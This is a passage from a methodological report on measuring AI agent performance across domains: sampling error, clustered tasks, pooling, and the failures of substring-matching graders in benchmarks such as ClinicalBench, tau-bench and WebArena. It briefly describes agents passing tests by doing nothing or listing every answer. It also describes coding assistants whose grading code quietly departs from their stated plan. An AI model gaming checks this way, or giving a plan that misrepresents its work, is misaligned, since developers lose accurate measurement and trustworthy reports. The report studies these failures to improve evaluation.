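Running each task more times shrinks only the second term. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and R is 1/6. For a domain with 45 tasks, the standard error falls from 7.5 points with one run per task to 6.1 with two, 5.3 with four and 4.7 with ten, but more runs can never bring it below 4.3. Ten runs of 45 tasks take 450 attempts, and spending those attempts on 450 different tasks would lower the standard error to 2.4 points.

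If an agent always gives the same result on a task, repeating the task doesn't make the estimate of its accuracy more precise. In *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) tested an agent that correctly judged whether each of 15 short texts complied with the law. When they repeated three of the texts five times each, its scores barely changed. The Wilson interval for its accuracy still runs from 80% to 100%, and for the five compliant texts alone it starts at 57%. The researchers warn that most of the violations were obvious and that the test had no borderline cases.

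Some newer methods set the number of runs for each task during the test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stops repeating a task once the agent's behaviour on it is clear and uses the remaining runs on less predictable tasks. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) keeps sampling until the intervals reach a chosen width. Both can save computing time, but the number of tasks stays the same.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, is a poor substitute for adding more tasks. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so the run-to-run variation disappears. But the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, leaving the total variance no lower than before. Lowering the temperature can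 also shift the score.

A developer can ignore the remaining error when checking whether a new version does better on these exact 45 tasks, but the error matters to a law firm that will give the agent different tasks.

### Tasks from the same source

The standard error formula assumes that tasks are independent. Ten questions about one contract carry less information than ten questions about ten contracts, because an agent that misreads the contract may get them all wrong. If each source supplies m tasks and results from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the sampling variance grows by the design effect,

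1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose that 45 legal tasks come from nine contracts, with five tasks each, and that results on tasks from the same contract have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, so the standard error at a 50% success rate rises from 7.5 to 10 percentage points, the same as for 25 independent tasks.

The effect can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared ways of choosing 100 school mathematics problems. The score's standard deviation between samples was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the sample had ten variants of each of ten templates.

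Programming tasks from the same software project had far less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks from 12 projects, the score on a random sample of 40 tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. When the sample was 20 tasks from each of two projects, the standard deviation was 9.0 points, about the same as for 26 random tasks.

A design effect of 1.2 would be enough to explain all the spread that remained for GPT-5.5 on AGORA after the variance correction. With five questions per source, a correlation of only 0.05 between answers to questions from the same source would produce it. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, explaining all the remaining spread would take a design effect of about 2.2.

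### Intervals for several domains at once

Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true score. If eight domains have independent intervals, the chance that at least one misses is about 34%. To keep the overall chance at or below 5%, an evaluator can give each interval an error rate of 0.05/8, which raises z from 1.96 to 2.73 and makes every interval wider.

These intervals also give a range for the true worst-domain score. If every true score lies inside its interval, the true minimum must lie between the smallest lower limit and the smallest upper limit. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, whose lowest score was 41.0% in finance, that range is 23% to 62%. For GPT-5.5, whose lowest was 38.0% in business, it is 22% to 57%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked above GPT-5.5 on worst-domain score by less than one point, which is far too small a difference to show that its true minimum is higher.

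Two agents can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap. With the wider intervals, GPT-5.5's business score could be as high as 57% and Gemini-3.1-Pro's as low as 53%, yet the difference is still statistically significant in a direct test after correcting for eight domains. *Don't Pass@k* accepts a difference only when the intervals don't overlap, so its rule will miss some real differences.

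### Partial pooling

Wider intervals show how uncertain a low score is but leave the score itself unchanged. Partial pooling moves each domain score towards the agent's average, and moves it further when the domain has few tasks or when the agent's true scores seem to differ little. In its simplest form, the pooled score is

B_d p_d + (1 − B_d) p̄, with B_d = τ² / (τ² + v_d),

where p̄ is the agent's domain-weighted average, τ² the corrected between-domain variance and v_d the domain's sampling variance. For GPT-5.5 in business, B_d is 11.17 / (11.17 + 47.12) = 0.19, so the score rises from 38.0% to 51.5%. For Gemini-3.1-Pro in finance, B_d is 0.51 and the score rises from 41.0% to 49.9%. All of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores become 46.8%, because its corrected variance is zero.

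DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result is overconfident, because a variance estimate of zero doesn't mean that its true scores are identical. Fuller Bayesian models avoid this by allowing for a range of possible variances. *Knowing When to Stop* uses such a model for repeated runs and reports that the estimates are more stable than when all items are treated as identical or as unrelated, especially when some items have many more runs than others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial comparing novices who had access to a language model with novices who had only the internet, analysed five tasks both separately and with partial pooling. The researchers kept the partially pooled model after checking how well each model predicted results left out of the analysis.

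Pooling assumes that an agent's results in one domain help predict its results in another. This is more plausible for cardiology and neurology than for medicine and law. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore pools subdomains within a domain but keeps domains separate. The estimate for a specialty with many tasks depends mostly on its own results, and the fewer tasks it has, the more the estimate depends on results from other specialties.

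Pooling also makes a truly exceptional weakness look milder. Pooled scores vary less than the true scores, so the lowest pooled score tends to overestimate the true worst-domain score. Pooled scores are better suited to estimating an agent's performance in a domain the user has already chosen.

### Choosing the number of tasks in advance

To estimate a domain's score to within m with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² tasks, where p is the expected score. The table assumes independent tasks, one run of each and scores near 50%, where uncertainty is greatest.

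| Aim | Tasks per domain |
|---|---|
| One domain score to within 10 points | 97 |
| One domain score to within 5 points | 385 |
| All eight domain scores to within 10 points | 187 |
| All eight domain scores to within 5 points | 748 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two chosen domains | 99 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two chosen domains | 393 |

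Measuring all eight domains to within five points would take almost 6,000 tasks, about 16 times as many as AGORA has.

For two models that answer the same questions, Miller gives the formula

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + R_A/K_A + R_B/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the models' chances of success. For each model, R is the run-to-run variance and K is the number of runs. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, the first bracket is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions when there is no run-to-run variation. The example uses ω² = 1/9, but its stated assumptions (variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, which lowers the number of questions to about 727.

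Under the same assumptions about question difficulty, but with ordinary run-to-run variation, two models must differ by about 27 points on a 45-question domain for a single run of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten runs of each model lower this threshold to 14 points, and unlimited runs lower it to 12.

Earlier results can supply the figures for such a plan. Qiu used ten randomly chosen public submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict how much the score's standard deviation would change if the tasks came from fewer projects. For samples from two or more projects, the predictions were within 3% of the median for 119 other submissions, and three submissions worked nearly as well as ten. Individual submissions varied more, so Qiu suggests recalculating the correlation once a new agent's results are available.

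Many tests with several domains have far fewer tasks than the table calls for. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *ADRA-Bank* that research agents perform inconsistently across academic fields, using 200 tasks divided equally among ten fields. If each task were marked right or wrong, an agent with a true score of 50% in every field would have an expected gap of about 34 points between its best and worst fields. Partial credit reduces that figure, because scores between 0 and 1 vary less than scores that can only be 0 or 1. A right-or-wrong test limited to 200 tasks could instead cover two fields with 100 tasks each, which would reduce the standard error of each field's score from 11 points to 5 but leave the other eight fields untested.

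## Why does substring matching misgrade answers?

Substring matching, a simple way to grade written answers automatically, marks an answer correct if the text of the reference answer appears anywhere in it. Because it compares characters rather than meanings, it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently and accept a wrong answer that contains the reference text. Adding tasks to a test reduces sampling error but doesn't correct these grading errors.

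### The algorithm

A typical substring grader works in three steps:

1. It normalises the agent's response and the reference answer, usually by converting both to lower case, removing punctuation and reducing repeated spaces to one.
2. It searches the normalised response for the normalised reference answer.
3. It records a success if it finds the reference answer and a failure if it doesn't.

If r is the response, a is the reference answer and N is the normalisation, the grade is

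g(r, a) = 1 if N(a) occurs in N(r), and 0 otherwise.

Some tasks have several reference strings. The grader may require all of them, as τ-bench does with the two amounts in its water-bottle task, or accept any one of them.

Normalisation can introduce its own errors. If the grader deletes punctuation, the reference answer "1.5 mg" becomes "15 mg", and an answer with ten times the right dose passes. If it replaces punctuation with spaces, "1,000" becomes "1 000" and no longer matches "1000".

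Test makers use substring matching because it costs almost nothing and needs no expert or model judge. It also gives the same response the same grade every time, and anyone with the responses can check the score.

Exact matching is stricter than substring matching and requires the whole response to equal the reference answer. A keyword list is looser and accepts any response that contains a word or phrase from the list, which need not include the reference answer. The table applies all three methods to invented responses to the medical task from the start of the report, in which the patient should stop taking metformin. The keyword list contains "metformin" and its brand name, "Glucophage".

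| Response | Right? | Exact matching | Substring matching | Keyword list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| She should stop metformin. | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| She should stop Glucophage. | Yes | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| She should stop atorvastatin and stay on metformin. | No | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

Substring matching passes any response that contains the reference answer, regardless of the surrounding text. This tolerance for extra words is its main advantage over exact matching, but also its main weakness. Adding text to a response can raise its grade but never lower it, and an agent that lists every possible answer will always pass.

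### Errors in medicine, law and technical work

All the examples in this table are invented.

| Field | Reference answer | Response | Right? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | myocardial infarction | He had a heart attack. | Yes | Wrong |
| Medicine | pneumonia | The scan shows no evidence of pneumonia. | No | Correct |
| Medicine | renal failure | The cause is adrenal failure. | No | Correct |
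| Law | the clause is unenforceable | The court refused to enforce the clause. | Yes | Wrong |
| Law | section 12 | Section 12 does not apply, so section 9 governs the claim. | No | Correct |
| Law | enforceable | The clause is unenforceable. | No | Correct |
| Technical work | systemctl restart cups | Run "service cups restart". | Yes | Wrong |
| Technical work | 10 | Set the limit to 100. | No | Correct |

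In medicine, many conditions and drugs have several names, so a correct answer can use a different name from the one in the reference answer. Medical records also mention conditions that the patient may not have. A doctor may have ruled out pneumonia, may only suspect it, or may be describing the patient's sister. A substring grader treats these statements alike because they all contain the word "pneumonia".

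Legal answers are often whole sentences, and a court's holding, the ruling that decides the case, can be worded in many ways. A grader that searches for one wording will reject most of the others. Lawyers also cite statutes and cases to explain why they don't apply, so an answer can contain the expected citation and still be wrong. In the lease task from the start of the report, the correct deadline was 1 November. A substring grader would reject "November 1" but accept "11 November", which contains "1 November". It would also accept "1 December under the lease, or 1 November if the amendment applies", which leaves the client to work out which date is right.

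In technical work, different commands can have the same effect. On many Linux systems, both commands in the table restart the print service. Checking the machine afterwards, as in the printer task, avoids the problem.

Some of these errors are easy to fix. If the grader requires the reference answer to begin and end at word boundaries, it no longer finds "10" in "100", "renal" in "adrenal" or "enforceable" in "unenforceable". But the same rule rejects "antibiotics" when the reference answer is "antibiotic", and "10ms" when it is "10". A list of synonyms would let the grader accept "heart attack" if the test's makers included it. Neither change helps with "no evidence of pneumonia", because neither accounts for how the rest of the sentence affects the word "pneumonia".

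### ClinicalBench: a keyword grader and a physician

*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) measured how often a keyword grader agreed with a physician. Its 400 questions test whether a system can tell, for example, a current condition from a past one, or a patient's illness from a relative's. They are about the hospital records of 43 patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the questions in several set-ups, including one without the patient's records and one with facts a retrieval system had selected from those records.

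The grader began as a substring matcher. Stinard then added word boundaries, but that version still gave credit for replies such as "insufficient information in the notes", because they contained words on its keyword lists. The third version marks most such refusals wrong. It also requires certain words in answers about the order of events and about changes between admissions, and it no longer guarantees partial credit for answers about duration that contain the right keywords. These changes reduced Claude's score without records from about 50% to 21.8%, and its score with retrieval from about 76% to 68.5%. All the results below come from the third version.

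Even this version has crude rules. For questions about uncertainty, family history and conditional statements, it does not use the reference answer and accepts any response that contains a word from the category's list, such as "if" or "pending" for conditional statements. For questions about current conditions, it accepts any response that contains "current", even if the response is that the condition was not found in the current records.

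One system in the study had no language model and answered over 98% of the questions with the same message, which began "No relevant". The grader treated "No" as a sign of a correct answer to questions about absent conditions. The system therefore scored 99.1% in that category and zero in the other eight, although Stinard puts its true accuracy at zero.

Stinard, an emergency physician, graded 240 of Claude's answers, two for each of 120 questions, without being told which set-up had produced them. The substring-matching grader agreed with the physician on 130 answers (54.2%), was too strict on 97 (40.4%) and was too lenient on 13 (5.4%). The published percentages imply roughly the following split, counting partly right answers as right.

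| | Physician: right | Physician: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Grader: wrong | 97 | 63 | 160 |
| Total | 164 | 76 | 240 |

The grader rejected 59% of the right answers and accepted 17% of the wrong ones. The wrong answers it accepted make up only 5.4% of all answers, partly because most answers were right. The physician judged about 61% of the rejected answers to be right.

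Two graders will sometimes agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here the grader accepted 80 of the 240 answers and the physician accepted 164. If their decisions were unrelated, they would agree on

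(80/240) × (164/240) + (160/240) × (76/240) = 0.44

of the answers. Kappa is therefore (0.54 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.18, which means that the grader was only a little better than chance at reproducing the physician's decisions.

### Results by type of question

The table gives percentages of answers, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of reviewed reference answers that the physician judged less than fully correct.

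| Question about | Answers | Agreement | Too strict | Too lenient | Defective references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statements | 20 | 35.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| Family history | 20 | 35.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Past conditions | 30 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 63.3 |
| Uncertain findings | 40 | 55.0 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 60.0 |
| Current conditions | 30 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 3.3 | 56.7 |
| Order of events | 40 | 57.5 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 50.0 |
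| Duration | 20 | 60.0 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 35.0 |
| Changes between admissions | 30 | 66.7 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 100.0 |
| Absent conditions | 10 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

The categories are too small for their exact order to mean much, but the grader clearly made different errors in different categories. On family history, the physician judged 90% of the answers at least partly right both with and without retrieval. The grader accepted half of the answers with retrieval and none without it, because cautious answers often lacked the words on its list.

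The grader had the opposite problem with questions about changes between admissions. It accepted all 15 answers produced with retrieval, but the physician found none of them fully right and seven partly right. The answers named medicines and used words such as "added" or "discontinued", but the grader didn't check whether they compared the two admissions correctly. This category accounts for eight of the 13 false acceptances.

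The errors also exaggerated the benefit of retrieval. On the 120 questions, the grader's scores rose from 10.8% without records to 55.0% with retrieval, a gain of 44 points. By the physician's assessment, the gain was 35 points counting only fully right answers, and 32 counting partly right answers as well. The grading errors therefore didn't cancel out, although Stinard argues that they do when the same model answers with and without retrieval. Answers with retrieval tended to repeat the category's wording, such as "Current state", which the grader rewarded.

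### How much of the error comes from wrong reference answers?

A grader can also fail because the reference answer is wrong. Stinard found that 56% of the reviewed reference answers were defective. A program had written most of them from the hospital notes, and it often treated "history of heart failure" as a resolved condition, but doctors use the phrase for a chronic illness. Another reference answer recorded no swelling in a patient whose examination notes described swelling in both legs.

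In a separate check, the program's rules for detecting negation and uncertainty assigned the right label to 89.4% of 189 mentions of medical conditions and found 96% of those that the notes described as absent. They were much worse at recognising uncertainty, and only half of the mentions they labelled "possible" were uncertain according to the physician. Adding similar rules to a substring grader would therefore fix many negation errors but could introduce other errors.

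Stinard attributes 63% of the false rejections and 85% of the false acceptances to defective reference answers. The 63% is less informative than it seems, because 56% of all the reference answers were defective, so about 56% of the false rejections would involve one even if the defects had no effect on grading.

Among the 106 answers whose references the physician had confirmed, the grader's verdict matched the physician's on 64.2%. It wrongly accepted 1.9% and wrongly rejected about 34%. For the other 134 answers, the rates calculated from the published figures are about 8% wrongly accepted and 46% wrongly rejected. Correcting every reference answer would therefore remove most of the false acceptances but probably leave a high rate of false rejections.

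The grader's rules lead to the same conclusion. In the three categories where the grader ignores the reference answer, it wrongly rejected 43 answers, or 44% of the total. A defective reference can't have affected these grades directly, although the program may have put some questions in the wrong category and so given the grader the wrong list of keywords.

The comparison with the grader depends on one physician, who also designed the retrieval system and founded a company that may commercialise it. Two outside physicians reviewed 100 of the answers and judged 61% to 64% of the reference answers defective, which supports the main finding about the reference answers. They agreed less about Claude's answers. One accepted 65 of the 100 as fully correct and the other accepted 39 (kappa 0.36), so no grader could have matched both.

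### Agents that do nothing or say everything

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding faults in agent tests. For substring matching, the checklist covers whether the grader accepts equivalent expressions, whether it handles words such as "not", and whether agents can pass by guessing or listing every possible answer. The team reviewed 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards, and assessed ten in detail. Of the 17, only τ-bench and WebArena used substring matching.

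In τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged, and these tasks don't require the reply to contain any particular text, so both pass.

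The database check causes this failure, not substring matching. Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that outputs all the data it can find, to expose the weakness in substring matching.

| Agent | Airline tasks passed (%) | Retail tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38.0 | 6.0 |
| Outputs all the data | 40.0 | 9.6 |
| Difference | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The checklist paper's summary attributes a 40% overestimate to agents that list every answer, but an agent that writes nothing can get 38 of those 40 points. Substring matching accounts for only the other 2 points, which come from tasks whose reference answer is text stored in the database, or something as short as "4".

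These figures also don't show how much GPT-4o's score was inflated. A capable agent that reads the rules and refuses the refund deserves to pass, but the result can't distinguish that agent from one that did nothing. Repeating the tasks doesn't help, because the do-nothing agent's pass^k is 38% for every k.

Misgrading also has a mixture of causes in WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on copies of websites. Zhu and colleagues say in the introduction to their paper that string matching raised scores by 5.2%, but their detailed assessment attributes an increase of 1.4% to 5.2% to substring matching and a model judge together. The substring matcher accepted answers padded with irrelevant material from the website, and the judge accepted empty replies to tasks that had no valid answer.

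In one task, the agent had to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered 53 minutes, with 45 for the walk and 8 for the drive, and the judge accepted it. A substring matcher searching for "63" would have correctly rejected this answer.

These results describe the benchmarks as they were in 2025, before revisions such as WebArena Verified.

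### Keyword graders that nobody asked for

Developers increasingly ask coding assistants to write their tests, and the assistants may choose keyword matching even when the plan calls for a better method. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave assistants the code of 20 agents and records of what the agents had done, then asked them to write programs to evaluate the agents. The agents' tasks ranged from planning trips to processing medical documents.

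One of three systematic failures was plan-code drift, as the researchers call it. The assistant would write a sensible plan to judge answers by their meaning, using a detailed rubric, and then write code that counted keywords. A developer who read only the plan would misunderstand what the scores measured.

Zhou and colleagues at Amazon Web Services then built EvalAgent, an assistant with instructions, templates and sample code for evaluation. They report that this material steered it away from shallow keyword matching. The share of generated programs that ran and produced meaningful results on the first attempt also rose from 17.5% to 65%. This measure excludes programs that give every agent the same score or use made-up data. A keyword counter could avoid both problems and still misgrade many answers, so the improvement doesn't show that the grading was accurate.

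The researchers also used a model to compare evaluation programs, including how closely the code followed the plan. The model's verdict on this matched the majority of three human experts in 60% of 40 cases, compared with 97.5% for the relevance of the measures. Departures from the plan may therefore be hard to detect automatically. Running the grader on a few correct answers with different wording, or wrong answers full of keywords, would expose them quickly.

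### When substring matching works

Substring matching can be accurate when a correct answer has only one likely form and a wrong answer is unlikely to contain it. Order numbers, error codes and amounts of money often meet both conditions. Zhu and colleagues credit τ-bench with allowing for different wordings, because its reference strings are as short as possible. An agent can tell a customer about a $54.04 refund in many ways, but it will almost certainly write the amount as "54.04".

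Short reference answers also need to be distinctive, because a wrong response can contain them by chance. Suppose a wrong response contains 20 random digits in a row. The chance that at least one is a "4" is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A particular four-digit sequence could start at any of 17 positions, so its chance of appearing is at most 17/10,000, or 0.17%. Real responses aren't random, but the calculation shows why a single digit is a poor reference answer.

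Making a reference answer longer reduces false acceptances but can increase false rejections, because a longer phrase can usually be worded in more ways. "Pneumonia" matches too many wrong answers by accident, while "the patient has bacterial pneumonia in the left lung" would reject most correct answers. Numbers and codes avoid this trade-off because extra digits make them more distinctive without adding new ways to write them.

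It also helps if the agent has to work out the answer rather than copy it. An agent that outputs a whole database will include every price stored there, but usually not the total refund for three particular items. Limiting the response length or requiring exactly one answer also makes it harder to pass by listing many possible answers.

Test makers can reduce false rejections by specifying the format, for example "give the amount in dollars to two decimal places". If the agent has to put its final answer in a separate field, they can use exact matching on that field, which also rejects answers that hedge or list several options. AGORA's check of a single final number is similar. Substring matching is still useful when the answer has to appear in ordinary conversation, as in τ-bench.

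Zhu and colleagues count an answer in the wrong format as a real failure. That is reasonable when another program will read the answer, because an agent that writes "fifty-four dollars" could stop a payment from going through. A customer would understand the same words, so a test of how well agents inform customers should accept either format.

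## How do grading errors distort comparisons between domains, and which graders do better?

A grader lowers a domain's score when it rejects correct work and raises it when it accepts incorrect work. If the grader makes more mistakes in one domain than in another, those mistakes can hide an agent's serious weakness or make an agent that is equally capable in both domains look uneven.

### An error model

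Suppose that an agent gives the right answer to a share p of a domain's tasks. Let s be the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect grader has s = 1 and f = 0. Accepted right answers make up s·p of all answers and accepted wrong answers make up f·(1 − p), so the measured score is

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

The table applies this to an invented agent that gets 80% of tasks right in every field.

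| Domain | Right answers accepted (s) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | True score (%) | Measured score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.60 | 0.05 | 80 | 49 |
| Law | 0.75 | 0.15 | 80 | 63 |
| Technical work | 0.95 | 0.02 | 80 | 76 |

The measured scores have a gap of 27 points and a standard deviation of almost 14, although the agent is equally good in all three fields. Subtracting the variance expected from chance would not remove this spread, because chance did not cause it.

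Grading errors can also hide a real difference. Suppose that another agent gets 90% right in medicine and 55% right in technical work. If f is 0.05 in both fields and s is 0.60 in medicine and 0.95 in technical work, the measured scores are

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 54.5% in medicine and

0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 54.5% in technical work.

The 35-point difference has disappeared from the measured scores. The same error rates can also reverse a ranking by worst-domain score. Suppose a second agent gets 70% right in medicine and 80% in technical work. Its true worst-domain score is 70%, compared with 55% for the first agent. But its measured scores are 43.5% in medicine and 77% in technical work, so its measured worst-domain score is 11 points lower than the first agent's.

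If s and f are the same in every domain, the distortion is milder. The equation rearranges to q = f + (s − f)p, so every difference between domains is multiplied by s − f and the domains stay in the same order. With s = 0.75 and f = 0.15 throughout, agent A's scores of 95%, 90% and 55% become 72%, 69% and 48%, and the standard deviation falls from 21.8 to 13.1 points.

### Correcting a score

Solving the equation for p gives the true score:

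p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the medical score of 49%, it gives (0.49 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.80, which is correct.

To use the formula, an evaluator has to estimate s and f by having people grade a sample of answers and comparing their verdicts with the grader's. Each domain needs its own sample. Using the medical error rates to correct the technical score of 76%, for example, would give an impossible score of about 130%. Each sample also has to contain enough right answers to estimate s and enough wrong ones to estimate f. The answers should come from the agent being tested, because the grader's error rates could differ between two agents of equal ability. In ClinicalBench, for example, the keyword grader favoured answers that repeated the wording of the question's category.

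The correction fails when s is close to f, because it divides every error in the measured score by s − f. The ClinicalBench grader accepted about 41% of right answers (s) and 17% of wrong ones (f), a difference of 0.24, so a one-point error in the measured score becomes an error of about four points in the corrected score. If s equals f, the measured score is the same for every agent, because the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

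Suppose that the grader scores n answers and that people grade a separate sample with n_r right answers and n_w wrong ones. The standard error of the corrected score is approximately

√[q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/n_r + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/n_w] / (s − f).

Suppose the agent that gets 90% right in medicine and 55% right in technical work has 400 automatically graded answers and 100 human-graded answers in each field. Its corrected medical score has a standard error of 9.7 points, compared with only 3.0 for the share of right answers among the 100 human-graded ones, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the automatic grades in medicine. In technical work, where the grader is much better, the corrected score has a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 5.0 for the human grades alone.

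### How grading error varies by subject

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) includes an early comparison of grading methods by subject. The researchers took questions from five subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and removed the answer options. LLaMA-2 13B-chat, an open model from Meta, answered in its own words. Some of the researchers graded the answers by hand, and the team compared these scores with those from substring matching and two model judges. The table gives the absolute difference from the human-graded score, in percentage points.

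| Subject | Substring matching | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 22.8 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| World religions | 21.6 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Chemistry | 13.8 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Anatomy | 13.3 | 1.5 | 14.8 |
| Mathematics | 12.4 | 3.7 | 14.8 |
| **Average** | 16.8 | 4.5 | 8.7 |

GPT-4 was the most accurate judge on average, but its error was 14.5 points in philosophy and at most 3.7 elsewhere. These errors are absolute differences, so they don't show whether a score was too high or too low, and the effect on a comparison between philosophy and chemistry depends on that. If each grader's errors in the two subjects went the same way, GPT-4 distorted the comparison by 13.5 points and substring matching by 9.0. If they went opposite ways, GPT-4 distorted it by 15.5 points and substring matching by 36.6. A grader with a lower average error can therefore be worse for comparing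 two particular subjects.

These figures can also understate how many answers a grader misjudges, because false acceptances offset false rejections in the total. When half the answers are right, s is 0.80, and f is 0.20, the measured score is correct even though the grader misjudges one answer in five. The graders in the table are long out of date, so the results are better evidence that errors vary by subject than of how accurate current graders are.

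A grader's error rates can change even when the subject is similar. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested graders on two sets of general-knowledge questions. Substring matching rejected 19 of 115 correct answers (17%) in the first set and an estimated 28% in the second. For exact matching, the figures were 42% and 82%. A likely reason is that many answers in the second set came from chatbots, which tend to answer in full sentences.

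Faulty test tasks are also more common in some professions than in others. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to build tasks from public documents in finance, law, medicine and energy. Before writing the question, the system gives a second model the evidence but not the conclusion and checks whether it reaches the same conclusion. This check exposed a fault in 5.9% of the proposed finance tasks and 16.2% of the proposed legal tasks. A later review sent back 47% of finance tasks and 38% of legal tasks because the question, reference analysis and scoring rules didn't agree or the rules excluded a reasonable alternative. The system repaired or discarded the faulty tasks, but a test without such checks could have many wrong reference answers in one field and few in another.

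### τ-bench before and after cleaning

Rabanser and colleagues measured how faulty tasks affect an agent's apparent accuracy and reliability by comparing results on the full τ-bench test with results on only the 26 sound airline tasks. The 24 faulty tasks included some with ambiguous instructions and others with wrong reference answers.

| Measure | Change after removing the faulty tasks |
|---|---|
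| Accuracy | Rose substantially for all agents |
| Predictability | Improved for almost all agents, and more than the other reliability measures |
| Safety | Improved for almost all agents |
| Consistency | No reliable improvement |
| Robustness | No reliable improvement |

Predictability improved mainly because the agents' confidence matched their measured accuracy more closely. Suppose an agent is 90% confident and gets 90% of tasks right. If the reference answers are wrong for a fifth of the tasks it solves, its measured accuracy is 72%, and it looks overconfident by 18 points. Removing those tasks shows its confidence was justified.

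The definitions of consistency and robustness suggest why these scores changed less. An agent that gives the same correct answer in five runs gets a consistency score of 1 whether the grader accepts all five answers or rejects them all. Robustness is a ratio of two accuracies, one measured before a change and one after. If the grader rejects the same share of right answers both times and accepts no wrong ones, its errors don't affect the ratio.

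The safety scores are harder to explain. GPT-4o judged safety from the record of each agent's actions, without using the reference database, so wrong reference answers can't have lowered these scores directly. Ambiguous instructions may have led agents to take actions that looked like violations. The faulty tasks may also have been harder than the others, so grading error may not account for all of the rise in accuracy.

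Faults on this scale could change a comparison between domains. In the original τ-bench results, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the 50 airline tasks. If all its airline successes came from the 26 sound tasks, its score on those tasks would be about 67%, higher than its retail score. That is the most favourable case, and the retail tasks may contain errors too. Still, the original scores are not enough to conclude that GPT-4o was worse at airline service.

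### Alternatives to substring matching

The best grader depends on what a correct result looks like.

| Correct result | Suitable grader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A number, date, code or list | A comparator for that type of answer | It can't judge explanations or open-ended answers |
| A change to a file, database or machine | A check of the final state | It misses rules broken along the way |
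| A short answer in free wording | A model judge with a reference answer | It may reject correct answers missing from the reference list |
| A memo, analysis or recommendation | A rubric written by experts | Errors on single criteria add up |

A test that covers several professions may need more than one of these graders. The error rates will then probably differ between domains, so people should check a sample of grades from each.

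### Comparators and checks of the final state

A type-aware comparator interprets an answer as a number, date or other type before comparing it with the reference. It can recognise "1 November" and "November 1" as the same date and "11 November" as a different one.

*WebArena Verified* applies this method to WebArena's website tasks. The team audited all 812 tasks, repaired faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. They replaced substring matching with comparators specific to each answer type, and required agents to answer in a fixed format with a status code. For tasks that change a website, the new grader also checks the data stored on the server. These revisions reduced false rejections by about 11% for the one agent the team evaluated. Because the team changed the tasks and the grader together, that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the comparators, and it doesn't measure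 how many false acceptances remain.

Checks of the final state suit tasks in which the agent has to do something rather than report an answer. A model judge that reads only the agent's messages can't tell whether a file was saved or a refund went through. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a basic limit of judges that rely on the text they receive. But if the test's makers recorded the wrong final state, such as the wrong booking, the check will reject every agent that makes the right one. It can also reject a valid solution that leaves the database in a different state or, as in τ-bench, accept an agent that did nothing.

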